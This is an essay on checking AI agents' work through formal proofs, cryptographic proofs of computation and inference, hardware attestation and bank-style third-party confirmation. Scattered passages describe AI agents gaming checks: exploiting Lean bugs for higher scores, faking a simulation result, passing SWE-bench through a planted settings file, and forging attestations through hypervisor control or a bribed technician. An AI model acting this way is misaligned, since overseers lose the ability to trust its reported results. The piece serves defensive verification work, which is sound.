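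However, strong models may find bugs faster than people notice them. Brossard quotes de Moura's reaction to the Collatz disproof: "This is going to keep happening." We know about the July and August bugs because the people who found them made them public. An AI company that trains agents on Lean problems may not notice when an agent starts exploiting a bug, since the only visible effect is a higher score. The temptation is greatest when a problem has no valid proof, because honest work can't succeed, as with the refund to a closed account.

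Two specialists have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts within a year. One of them wins if somebody publishes such a proof that passes Comparator and claims something important enough for experts to discuss. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine it, and the flaw must take at least 48 hours to find. The flaw can be a bug or a subtly misstated theorem. He expects to win because AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean, and this kind of training keeps producing models that cheat.

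His opponent also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks a fake will be hard to hide from experts, who can export a suspicious proof as plain data, load it into a clean copy of Lean and inspect each part in many ways. For example, the expression in the Collatz disproof causes an error when someone writes it out as ordinary source code. He is more worried about exploits buried in very large proofs, since a model can easily write 100 million lines.

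The Collatz disproof lasted three days, though it isn't clear how much of that time experts spent on it. It claimed to settle a famous problem, so it was bound to attract attention. A false proof that a shop's refund code is correct would attract much less, and it could stay in use until a customer complained.

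## Cryptographic proofs that a computation was run

A Lean proof can show what the refund code would do with any order, but not that anyone has run the code. Sometimes running a program is the whole task. Suppose the shop has a program that simulates a year of deliveries to work out what a new warehouse would save. The manager's laptop would take a month to run it, so the agent rents a powerful server and reports the next day that the saving is £212,480. No bank or database holds this figure for the manager to check. The agent could have simulated one week and multiplied by 52, or made the number up.

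In delegated computation, a verifier with little computing power must check that a powerful, untrusted machine ran a particular program on a particular input. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) gives the example of SETI@home, which sent radio telescope recordings to volunteers' computers to search for signs of extraterrestrial life. A volunteer could report finding nothing without having run the search. The platform behind the project suggested giving each piece of work to several volunteers and assuming that most of them answered correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues instead wanted a proof that an honest server could produce in a reasonable time and that a verifier could check much faster than rerunning the computation.

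### Checking a sum without adding it up

Their method builds on the sum-check protocol, which dates from the early 1990s and is still used in many systems. The protocol lets a verifier check a very long sum with very little adding. A small example is easy to work by hand.

All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts, so 106 becomes 5. Take

$$g(x,y) = 2xy + x + 3$$

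When x and y are each 0 or 1, g takes the values 3, 3, 4 and 6, which add up to 16. The prover, the machine that wants to convince the verifier, claims that the sum is 16. The two then do the following:

1. The prover leaves x open, adds g(X,0) to g(X,1) and sends the result, 4X + 6. The verifier tries 0 and 1, gets 6 and 10, and sees that they add up to 16.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 20, and works out that 4X + 6 is 86 there. The prover now has to show that g(20,0) and g(20,1) add up to 86.
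3. The prover sends g(20,Y), which is 40Y + 23. The verifier tries 0 and 1 again and gets 23 and 63, which add up to 86.
4. The verifier picks a second random number, say 9. The prover's line gives 383 there, which is 80 modulo 101. The verifier calculates g(20,9) itself, also gets 80, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims 17. It can't send 4X + 6, because the verifier would get 16. It has to send a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 17, such as 5X + 6. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and this stays true modulo 101 because 101 is prime. These two cross at 0. Unless the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover still has a false claim to defend. If the verifier picks 20, for example, the prover has to defend a value of 5 when the true one is 86. It can send another false line in the next round, but that line also meets the true one at most once. If the verifier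 misses both crossing points, its own calculation of g exposes the lie. The prover therefore escapes with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{101} + \frac{1}{101} = \frac{2}{101}$$

This is about 2%, and it holds however much computing power the prover has.

*SumCheck* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that a verifier will accept a false claim about the sum of a polynomial $g$ with a probability of at most $md/p$, where $g$ has $m$ variables, none raised to a power above $d$, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$. A sum over 30 variables has more than a billion terms, but the verifier reads only 30 short messages and evaluates $g$ once. If $d$ is 1 and $p$ is 128 bits long, the probability of accepting a false claim about this sum is below 1 in 10³⁶.

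The prover must not be able to predict the random numbers. If it knew the first one would be 20, it could send the false line 48X + 35. At 0 and 1 this line gives 35 and 83, which add up to 118, or 17 modulo 101. At 20 it gives 86 modulo 101, the same as the true line. Everything the prover sent afterwards could be true, and the verifier would certainly accept the false sum of 17.

### From a sum to a whole program

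To apply this to a program, Goldwasser and colleagues first write the program as a circuit, which is a stack of layers of simple operations. Each operation takes two values from the layer below and adds or multiplies them. The input is at the bottom and the output at the top. Katz, in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications*, numbers the layers downwards from the output, and writes the value of operation $a$ in layer $i$ as

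$$W_i(a) = \sum_{b,c} \Big[ \mathrm{add}_i(a,b,c)\big(W_{i+1}(b) + W_{i+1}(c)\big) + \mathrm{mult}_i(a,b,c)\,W_{i+1}(b)\,W_{i+1}(c) \Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{add}_i(a,b,c)$ is 1 if operation $a$ adds the values of $b$ and $c$, and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{mult}_i$ does the same for multiplication. Almost every term is zero, but writing the operation this way turns a claim about one layer into a sum over the next layer down. Sum-check can handle that sum once polynomials have replaced the tables of 0s and 1s. This leaves a claim about the lower layer, and the prover and verifier repeat the process until they reach the input. The verifier already has the input, so it can check the last claim itself.

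The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but hardly at all with the number of operations in each layer. The method therefore works best for programs that run many operations in parallel, and is less useful for a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Like sum-check, it is sound even against a cheater with unlimited computing power.

### Proofs that anyone can check later

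So far the verifier has to stay online to supply random numbers. In 1986, Fiat and Shamir removed this requirement by having the prover generate each number itself, by hashing everything it has sent so far. A hash function turns any data into a random-looking number that nobody can predict without computing it. If the prover swaps 5X + 6 for another line, the hash changes too, so the prover can't easily choose a line to fit the number. The verifier recomputes the hashes afterwards. Kalai (2024), in *Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments (SNARGs) for NP*, applies this method to the 2008 protocol to get a single-message proof.

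The drawback is that a cheater can now test false proofs in private until one passes. In the example above, finding a false proof of 17 that passes would take about 50 attempts on average, which a computer can make almost instantly. Real systems use far larger numbers to make this search impractical, but their soundness holds only against machines with limited computing power.

A SNARK, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, is a short proof sent in a single message. It is called an "argument" because it is only secure against cheaters with limited computing power. SNARKs usually involve a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes a large body of data, such as a shop's delivery records, before the prover can know the challenges. Many SNARKs are also zero-knowledge, which means they reveal nothing about the private data except that the claim is true.

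The usual security argument for Fiat and Shamir's method treats the hash function as perfectly random, but a real hash function is a program. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov exploited this to prove false statements in a standard kind of proof system that is based on the 2008 protocol and used in practice. Such a system can prove things about any program, including one that contains the system's own hash function and can therefore compute the next challenge. The attacker designs this program so that the false claim and the true one agree at that challenge, as 48X + 35 and 4X + 6 agree modulo 101 at X = 20. The researchers also showed that, for any program, an attacker can write another that behaves identically and then "prove" that it produces whatever output the attacker wants.

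Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but predicts no practical break from it, because the programs involved are so contrived. However, an agent trained to get proofs accepted might write such a program. The attack depends on who chooses the program. If the manager supplied the delivery simulation, the agent can't add the copy of the hash function that the attack needs. But if the agent wrote it, tests wouldn't reveal the rigging, since the rigged program gives the same outputs as a correct one.

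### Proving what a language model computed

People who pay to use a language model can't tell from the text they get back whether the company ran the model it advertised or a smaller one that costs less to run. A proof of inference shows that a model with particular committed weights (the numbers it learned in training) produced a given text from a given prompt.

Language model computations are awkward to prove because they normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round as they go. The rounding can vary with how many requests a chip is handling at once, so the same prompt may not give exactly the same result twice. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues) presents a version of sum-check that tolerates small errors. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) instead converts the model to whole numbers and fixes every rounding step in advance.

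Modulo 101, a prover can claim that the whole-number sum in the example is 117 and pass every check, because 117 and 16 leave the same remainder. Sable works modulo a prime of about two billion, which is fast, but a careless design could produce values larger than that prime. Sable therefore also has to prove that the values stay within bounds.

Proofs of inference have improved quickly. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one system took 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of one) for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also cites an estimate that another system, zkLLM, would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Solberg proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in a minute and a half on a single graphics chip.

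*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM on a smaller model, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested versions of GPT-2 on ordinary processors. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) handled a model with 70 billion parameters by proving only part of the computation. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve system, which handles a much larger model, though that model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters per token.

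| Model | Parameters | What the proof covered | Proving time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One token | 2,646 s | *DiFR* |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | One inference, with zkLLM | 388 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | One pass through the model, with zkLLM | 803 s | *DiFR* |
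| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | Solberg |
| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | 5 of 163 pieces of the computation | 1,259 s | Lim and Yong |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | 1,024-token windows, in batches of 24 | About 111 tokens per second | Solberg, on FlashProve |

Proving times are measured on different hardware, and times per token can be misleading. For short texts, most of the proving time goes to the model's weights, which the prover has to process regardless of the number of tokens. When Lim and Yong doubled a text from 8 tokens to 16, the proving time for a small model rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds.

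Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. At public prices for graphics chips, that comes to 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, described such systems as early-stage infrastructure. That still seems fair for a busy chat service, but an auditor who checks a few important answers could probably afford such a system already.

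Using whole numbers also reduces accuracy. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Two newer models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof covers the whole-number version, so a company has to serve that version to its customers.

Systems also differ in how much of an answer they check. Sable checks every token, the stopping rule and the random choices between likely tokens. FlashProve's proofs are much smaller and keep the weights secret, but by default each one checks a single token. According to Solberg, FlashProve also accepts an answer the company has cut short, treating it as a shorter answer.

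### Proving only a sample

Lim and Yong save time by splitting the computation into 163 pieces and proving only five of them. The company commits to the values that pass between the pieces before it learns which pieces it must prove. It always proves the first and last, plus three of the other 161 chosen at random. If one of those 161 is false, the chance of catching it is 3 in 161, or about 1.9%. An auditor would need 160 independent checks of the same fault to have a 95% chance of catching it.

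No matter how strong the proof of each piece is, the method as a whole is a costly signal, like the manager's spot checks, because it relies on a penalty to deter lying. That penalty must exceed 526 to deter a lie worth 10, compared with 90 for the refunds.

The company must also be unable to predict which pieces will be sampled. If the sample depends only on the company's own commitments, the company can fake a value, see which pieces are sampled and try again until the sample misses the fake. Lim and Yong measured this attack on GPT-2, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. They recommend first recording the commitments with an outside service, then taking the random numbers from a source the company doesn't control.

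### Checkpoints as evidence of training

Proving that a company trained a model in a certain way is much harder than proving that a model produced one answer, because training repeats a similar calculation a huge number of times. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a system that needs 882 seconds per training step for a network of only 10 million parameters. They instead prove how well the finished model does on a test, which doesn't show how the company trained it. The auditor chooses the questions after the company has committed to the weights, so the company can't train the model on them. Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, by adding up measurements of the separate operations.

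Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed evidence that takes much less computation to produce than a cryptographic proof. The trainer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, as checkpoints, together with the data used in between. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. It can't require an exact match, because training rarely repeats exactly on different machines.

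Jia and colleagues defined a spoof as a false training record that passes verification and takes less computation to produce than honest training. They argued that reconstructing a plausible training history from the finished weights would take at least as much computation as the training itself.

Zhang and colleagues, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), found an easier way to fake a training history. They invented a series of intermediate weights, then made small changes to the training data until training on it led from each invented checkpoint to the next. This takes less computation because the invented history can have far fewer steps than the real one. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang and colleagues presented spoofs that needed even less computation and worked under more versions of the check. They concluded that nobody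 could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

Sum-check and proof-of-learning both ask the prover to answer for a few random points in a long calculation. Sum-check limits every possible cheat by relying on the theorem that two different lines cross at most once. Proof-of-learning had only an argument that certain cheats would take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues' attack on it also required the freedom to alter the training data. Requiring the trainer to commit to the data beforehand would remove that freedom, but proof-of-learning would still lack a theorem covering every cheat.

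SNARKs also depend on unproven assumptions, mainly about hash functions and certain hard mathematical problems. But these assumptions are few and precise, and cryptographers have spent decades trying to break them.

### Two workers and a judge

If the manager can hire two servers whose operators don't trust each other, a much simpler method called refereed delegation is available. Both servers run the delivery simulation, and the manager accepts the saving if they report the same figure. If they disagree, a judge finds the first step where their computations differ and reruns only that step. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this method around 2011.

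*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes how the judge finds the disputed step. Each server can produce a fingerprint of its machine's entire state, including memory, after any step. The servers agree about the start and disagree about the end, so the judge asks both for their fingerprints at the halfway point. If these match, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Each question halves the range, so a billion steps take 30 questions. This leaves one step where the servers agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. A single step reads and writes only a few values in memory, and the fingerprints let the judge check those values without loading the rest.

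*Verde* (2025) adapts the method to machine learning. The judge first narrows the dispute to one training step, then to the first operation in that step where the two sides differ, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The second stage cuts the judge's work by a factor of about 100.

Running the simulation twice takes roughly double the computation, compared with 41 times or more for Sable's proofs. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that protocols of this kind are simpler and much more efficient than those for a single untrusted prover. The method needs only one honest server, whereas a vote among the SETI@home volunteers would need an honest majority. Calculations must also give the same result on every machine, or honest servers will disagree over rounding errors and the judge will have to settle the dispute.

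If both servers take the same shortcut, they don't disagree, so the judge never learns of it. Two copies of one agent would therefore make a poor pair, particularly if each could see the other's work, as the agents in Vaid's experiments could.

### What the computation can't see

A proof of the delivery simulation would show that the manager's program, given a particular file of deliveries, produces £212,480. If the agent put the file together, it could have left out the most expensive routes. The manager can prevent this by making the fingerprint from the shop's own records before the agent gets involved. But the proof would still be valid if the records were wrong or the program ignored the rent on the new warehouse.

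Lim and Yong point out a similar gap in proofs about language models. A commitment identifies a set of weights but doesn't show which advertised model they belong to, so somebody still has to confirm that they are from the model the customer paid for. Lim and Yong also distinguish the soundness of the proof from whether the circuit correctly represents the intended model.

For agents, the most serious gap is in the model's input. An agent passes text between a model and its tools, and Solberg warns that text from a tool counts as part of the proven prompt only if the customer can check where it came from. In the broken kettle example, the model receives "payment accepted" and outputs "refund issued". A proof of inference would establish that this model produced that output from that input, but not whether the input came from the payment service or the agent's own software made it up. A signature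 from the payment service would show that the text came from there.

Proving that the refund program ran wouldn't show that the refund was paid either. The proof could show that the program produced an instruction to pay £40 to the right customer, but sending that instruction to the bank is not part of the computation.

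## Hardware attestation

In remote attestation, the processor that runs a program signs a statement identifying the program, and anyone who trusts the processor's manufacturer can check the signature from anywhere. For many programs, this takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof.

### How a chip identifies a program

Many server processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a part of memory that the processor stops other software on the machine from reading or changing. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that even the cloud provider's operating system can't access it. Many designs also encrypt this memory. Intel's versions are SGX, which protects parts of individual programs, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines (simulated computers that share a real one). AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Amazon rents out its own, Nitro Enclaves.

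As a program loads, the processor hashes the code to identify the exact program. It can then sign the hash with a key derived from a secret inside the chip. The machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read this key. The manufacturer certifies the key with a signature from its own key, often through intermediate certificates. Anyone can follow this chain of certificates back to the manufacturer to confirm that the signature on the hash came from a genuine chip.

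### A grader on someone else's server

Suppose the shop hires a contractor to fix its refund code, and the contractor's agent does the work. The contractor won't hand over the code before the shop pays, and the shop won't pay before the code has passed its tests. They can settle this by running the shop's grader in a protected environment on the contractor's server:

1. The agent starts the grader, and the processor hashes the grader's code as it loads.
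2. The agent sends the shop a hash of the finished refund code, which fixes the code without revealing it.
3. The shop replies with a fresh random number.
4. The grader uses this number to choose 50 orders, runs the refund code on them and finds that all 50 refunds are right.
5. The grader hashes the random number, the refund code's hash and the result together, and the processor signs this along with the grader's own hash.
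6. The shop checks the certificates and the signature, compares the grader's hash with that of its own copy, and recomputes the hash from step 5. If everything matches, it pays.

Apart from the random number, this follows the procedure that Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out. Write $m$ for the grader's hash, $n$ for the random number, $h$ for the refund code's hash and $r$ for the result. The processor's signature is then

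$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(m,\ \mathrm{Hash}(n, h, r)\big)$$

Without $n$, the agent could send an old report again. It could also run the grader repeatedly and send only a lucky result. Code that gets 5% of orders wrong would need about 13 runs, on average, to pass all 50 tests once. Because $n$ determines the orders, running the grader again gives the same result. The agent has to commit to its code before it sees $n$. Otherwise, it could work out the 50 orders and hard-code the answers. The shop should also count how many numbers it gives out, since an agent that failed could keep asking for another.

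### What the signature leaves open

If every check passes, the shop knows that a genuine chip loaded its grader. It also knows that the result came from this refund code, because the grader does the hashing and the shop knows what the grader's code does. But the shop doesn't know whether the grader is any good, because a grader that never tested a discounted order would get an equally valid signature.

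Attestation wouldn't have prevented false passes on SWE-bench either. If its evaluator had run in a protected environment, the nine-line settings file in the submission would still have changed the test results, and the processor would have signed the false pass. The protection keeps out other software on the machine but not files in the submission, so the grader has to run the agent's code in a sandbox inside the protected environment. Jin and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in their own system, where an agent loads after the processor has hashed everything else. They suggest limiting that agent to written instructions that can't run as code.

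The approved hash can also go out of date. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), an attestation's value depends partly on how current the list of approved software is. If the shop fixes a flaw in its grader but leaves the old hash on its list, the agent can run the old grader and still pass.

The program's inputs may also be false. A tool server is a program that passes an agent's requests to outside services and returns the replies. If an attested tool server reads the refund's status from a database that the agent can edit, the signature covers whatever the agent wrote there. The server could instead connect to the payment service, check that service's certificate and include the reply in the hash. This would partly fill the gap Solberg identified, that proofs of inference don't show where a tool's text came from. The shop would still have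 to trust the payment service to be right about the £40.

### Attested agents and audits

Jin and colleagues built their system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Users have no way of checking a developer's claim that an agent's answers go through a guardrail, a program that blocks unsafe or false ones. In this system, the attested program contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's input and output. People chatting with the agent on Telegram could ask for a signed report on any answer.

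The researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. The checks caught every change. With the protection, answers and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer. Producing a signed report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds.

These figures leave out most of the heavy computation, because the protected program used language models running elsewhere, which it reached over the internet. Users also have to trust the companies running those models. Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails that Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content. They say that a signed report doesn't prove an answer is safe, particularly because a dishonest developer can study the open-source guardrail and find ways around it.

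Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran the language model inside the protected environment as well. Their system is an attested grader for an AI company and an auditor that don't trust each other. The company wants to keep its model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep its test questions secret. Both send encrypted files to the protected program, which runs the tests and publishes a single score. The signature ties that score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Customers who later use the model can get a signed report showing that it is the one that earned the score.

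The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on three benchmarks, with 500 prompts for each. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on the same number of unprotected CPU cores and $0.12 on the GPU. Using CPUs instead of a GPU raised the cost about 22-fold. The protection then roughly doubled it, mainly because it required a server that cost twice as much per hour, though it slowed the model by only about 10%. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses protected GPUs to cost about five times as much as ordinary use.

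Solberg's Sable takes at least 41 times as long as the computation. Nobody has timed the two methods on the same job here, so the comparison is rough. But if the warehouse simulation took a day, a 10% slowdown would add two or three hours, while a proof at Sable's rate would take about six weeks.

Other researchers want to attest what an agent did, rather than only which program ran. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on shared supercomputers. AEGIS derives limits from the job an agent has permission to do, then attests whether the agent's observed actions stayed within them. It also looks for suspicious patterns across agents on the same cluster. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes combining existing attestation standards with records of agents' actions. Such records could reveal that an agent had refunded the wrong customer,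 but an agent that did nothing would presumably stay within the limits AEGIS sets.

### A circuit board between the processor and its memory

All of these systems rely on nobody reading or changing the protected memory. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that read or changed it using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. A fourth followed in September 2026.

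| Attack | Type of memory | What the board does | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 (older servers) | Redirects memory addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Reads encrypted data in transit | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 (current servers) | Reads encrypted data in transit | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Makes the memory ignore some updates | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

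The equipment isn't expensive. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, says its module cost less than 50 euros. TEE.fail used second-hand laboratory equipment, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Both attacks require access to the inside of the server, and TEE.fail also requires control of its operating system. According to a report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, TEE.fail takes three minutes.

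The attacks that read memory exploit a shortcut in the encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. Someone watching the traffic can gradually work out what the text stands for. Intel's processors keep their signing keys in this memory, and TEE.fail reports extracting keys from machines that Intel's checks still rated as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for a program that never ran. The first fake requires a circuit board and physical access to the server, but later ones require almost nothing more until the manufacturer cancels the key.

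Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both manufacturers had already stated these limits, but many customers use the technology to protect their data from the company that owns the server, and that company can physically open the server.

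### What changed in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) made the attack smaller and more reliable, using a board that runs at the memory's full speed and has a listed parts cost of $159. An attacker who controls the server's software needs one short visit to install the board and can do the rest remotely. The board drops chosen updates to memory, and the processor doesn't detect this because the old data still decrypts correctly.

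On TDX, the researchers used this to forge an attestation without stealing a key. They started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded hash with the hash of a trusted machine. The processor then signed the false hash with its real key. In the refund example, the contractor could load a grader that passes everything and give it the hash of the shop's grader. All the shop's checks in step 6 would succeed.

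Some attacks in 2026 did not require physical access to the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how anyone who controls a server's hypervisor, the software that runs its virtual machines, can forge valid SEV-SNP reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) uses software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys.

Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found a separate weakness that lets an attacker silently divert an attested connection from a genuine protected server to a compromised one, as SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports. They tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among other systems.

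Sakurai thinks it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix in 2026, because the manufacturers would have to change the encryption built into their processors. Sakurai's TEE Anchor checks who manages the machine. Every chip has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation report or the certificates that come with it. A cloud company can sign certificates for the identifiers of the machines in its guarded data centres, and a verifier can then reject any other chip. An attacker who extracted a key from a server at home would still have the wrong identifier. In tests on Intel hardware, this added about five milliseconds to each check.

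*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a similar scheme that Intel is developing for its own processors. Under these schemes, the customer must rely on the owner's locks and staff. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware), but DDRop affects both.

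### Who could open the server

An agent can't install a circuit board, but it could persuade or pay someone who can, and DDRop needs only one visit. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, system administrators and contractors among the people who might have the necessary access, and also mention tampering during delivery. An agent that controls the hypervisor wouldn't need an accomplice for an attack like Mior, so keeping an agent away from the hardware isn't enough if it has administrator rights on the host.

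Attestation is most useful when the verifier doesn't control the machine. Here the contractor controls it and gets paid if the code passes, so the contractor is a more obvious suspect than the agent. The shop could insist on a server in a large cloud company's data centre and check the company's certificate for the chip. To fake the attestation, the contractor would then need help from the company's staff or a flaw that works from inside a rented virtual machine.

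Nobody would bribe a technician over a £40 refund, but an AI company might if millions of pounds depended on an audit of its model. The bribe would then make up most of the cost of faking the result, since the board costs only $159. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that faking a score would require a successful attack on each. However, a successful attack on any one of them could expose the secret weights and test questions.

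## Confirmation by a third party: banks, websites and receipts

A processor's signature covers a program and its output, but not whether £40 reached a customer's account. To confirm the payment, the shop needs a statement from someone who can see the account, such as the bank. Auditors have long asked a company's bank how much cash the company has, because the company may have reasons to exaggerate. However, fraudsters have often faked the bank's reply.

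### Who answered the auditors

At the end of 2002, a Cayman Islands subsidiary of the Italian food company Parmalat supposedly held €3.95 billion at Bank of America in New York. According to the SEC, the US stock market regulator, the account didn't exist, and the bank letter confirming it to the subsidiary's auditors was a forgery.

Parmalat's auditors were right to ask for a confirmation, but Parmalat had them send the request to an address that belonged to one of its own lawyers, according to Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*. The forgers therefore never had to deceive the bank. *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* dates the forged letter to 6 March 2003. The forgery was not discovered until December, when the auditors asked Bank of America's New York branch and learned that the subsidiary had no account there.

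The German payments company Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing, as the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, records. Wirecard had said for years that a trustee in Singapore was keeping much of its cash at OCBC Bank. From 2016 to 2018, its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead of checking with OCBC, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had such an account.

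The trustee nearly exposed Wirecard's fraud in March 2016. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) describes how poor coordination between people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich left Wirecard's managers scrambling to explain a statement by the trustee. He then confirmed to EY that he did hold the cash. EY could write to the trustee at any time, but Wirecard could also write to him before he replied.

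KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) found that the sums in Wirecard's books matched those the trustee had confirmed. The match did not show that the sums were correct, because Wirecard had copied its figures from the trustee's confirmations.

By early 2020, the money was supposedly in two Philippine banks under a new trustee. KPMG's investigators went in person, and a branch employee told them one of the banks was holding balances for Wirecard. EY also passed on scanned confirmations from both banks. KPMG still wouldn't vouch for the confirmations until the offices responsible for such inquiries had replied to it directly, and the pandemic had delayed those replies.

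In June, EY took the documents to one of the banks, BPI, according to Inquirer's *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims* (2020). BPI called them spurious. The other bank, BDO, said its document had forged signatures, according to Rappler. Wright's *Wirecard* reports that both banks said they had dismissed junior officers involved in issuing the documents. A court is due to rule on 14 January 2027 on whether Wirecard's former chief executive and two co-defendants were criminally responsible, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

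### What US auditors have to do

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, has since replaced its standard on confirmations. According to the Federal Register (2023), its inspectors kept finding problems, and it had punished auditors for failing to keep control of the confirmation process. The new standard applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

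The PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires the auditor to choose what to confirm, check the bank's address, send the request straight to the bank and receive the answer straight from it. If the answer goes to the company instead, the auditor must ask the bank to send it again. A reply that comes from an unexpected address, or lacks a signature or any trace of the original request, is a warning that somebody may have intercepted it. An oral reply counts as no reply, so the branch employee's assurance about Wirecard would not have counted.

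Auditors can use an outside company to carry the messages, unless the company under audit could override the outside company's safeguards. They also have to consider any reason they know of that the person answering might mislead them. EY would have had to consider this about Wirecard's trustee if the standard had applied.

*AS 2310* also notes that an auditor may get better evidence by leaving the amount blank on the confirmation form. A bank clerk can sign a form that says "€3.95 billion" without looking anything up, but has to open the account to fill in a balance. However, fewer people reply to blank forms. A shop can do the same by asking the payment service what happened to the kettle order, instead of asking it to confirm a £40 refund.

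None of this reliably stops an accomplice who answers from a real bank address. Brian Fox, whose company runs a network that carries confirmations between auditors and banks, told Kahn that the accomplice rarely has the authority to answer and that auditors rarely check. He has a service to sell, but the dismissed junior officers fit his description.

For cash, an auditor can also get good evidence by personally viewing the account on the bank's secure website. If someone else views it and reports what they saw, the evidence has the same weakness as Wirecard's screenshots.

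### Why a saved web session proves nothing to an outsider

Suppose a contractor's agent pays the shop's refunds from an account that only the contractor can log in to. The agent opens the bank's website, finds the £40 payment and saves everything the site sent, including the original encrypted data. The shop still can't tell whether the agent made up the saved data.

Secure websites use an encryption system called TLS. When a visitor connects to a bank's website, the site signs its part of an opening exchange, which shows the visitor that it is the real bank. The two sides also use this exchange to agree on secret session keys. They then encrypt every message with these keys and attach a tag, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the message on the way.

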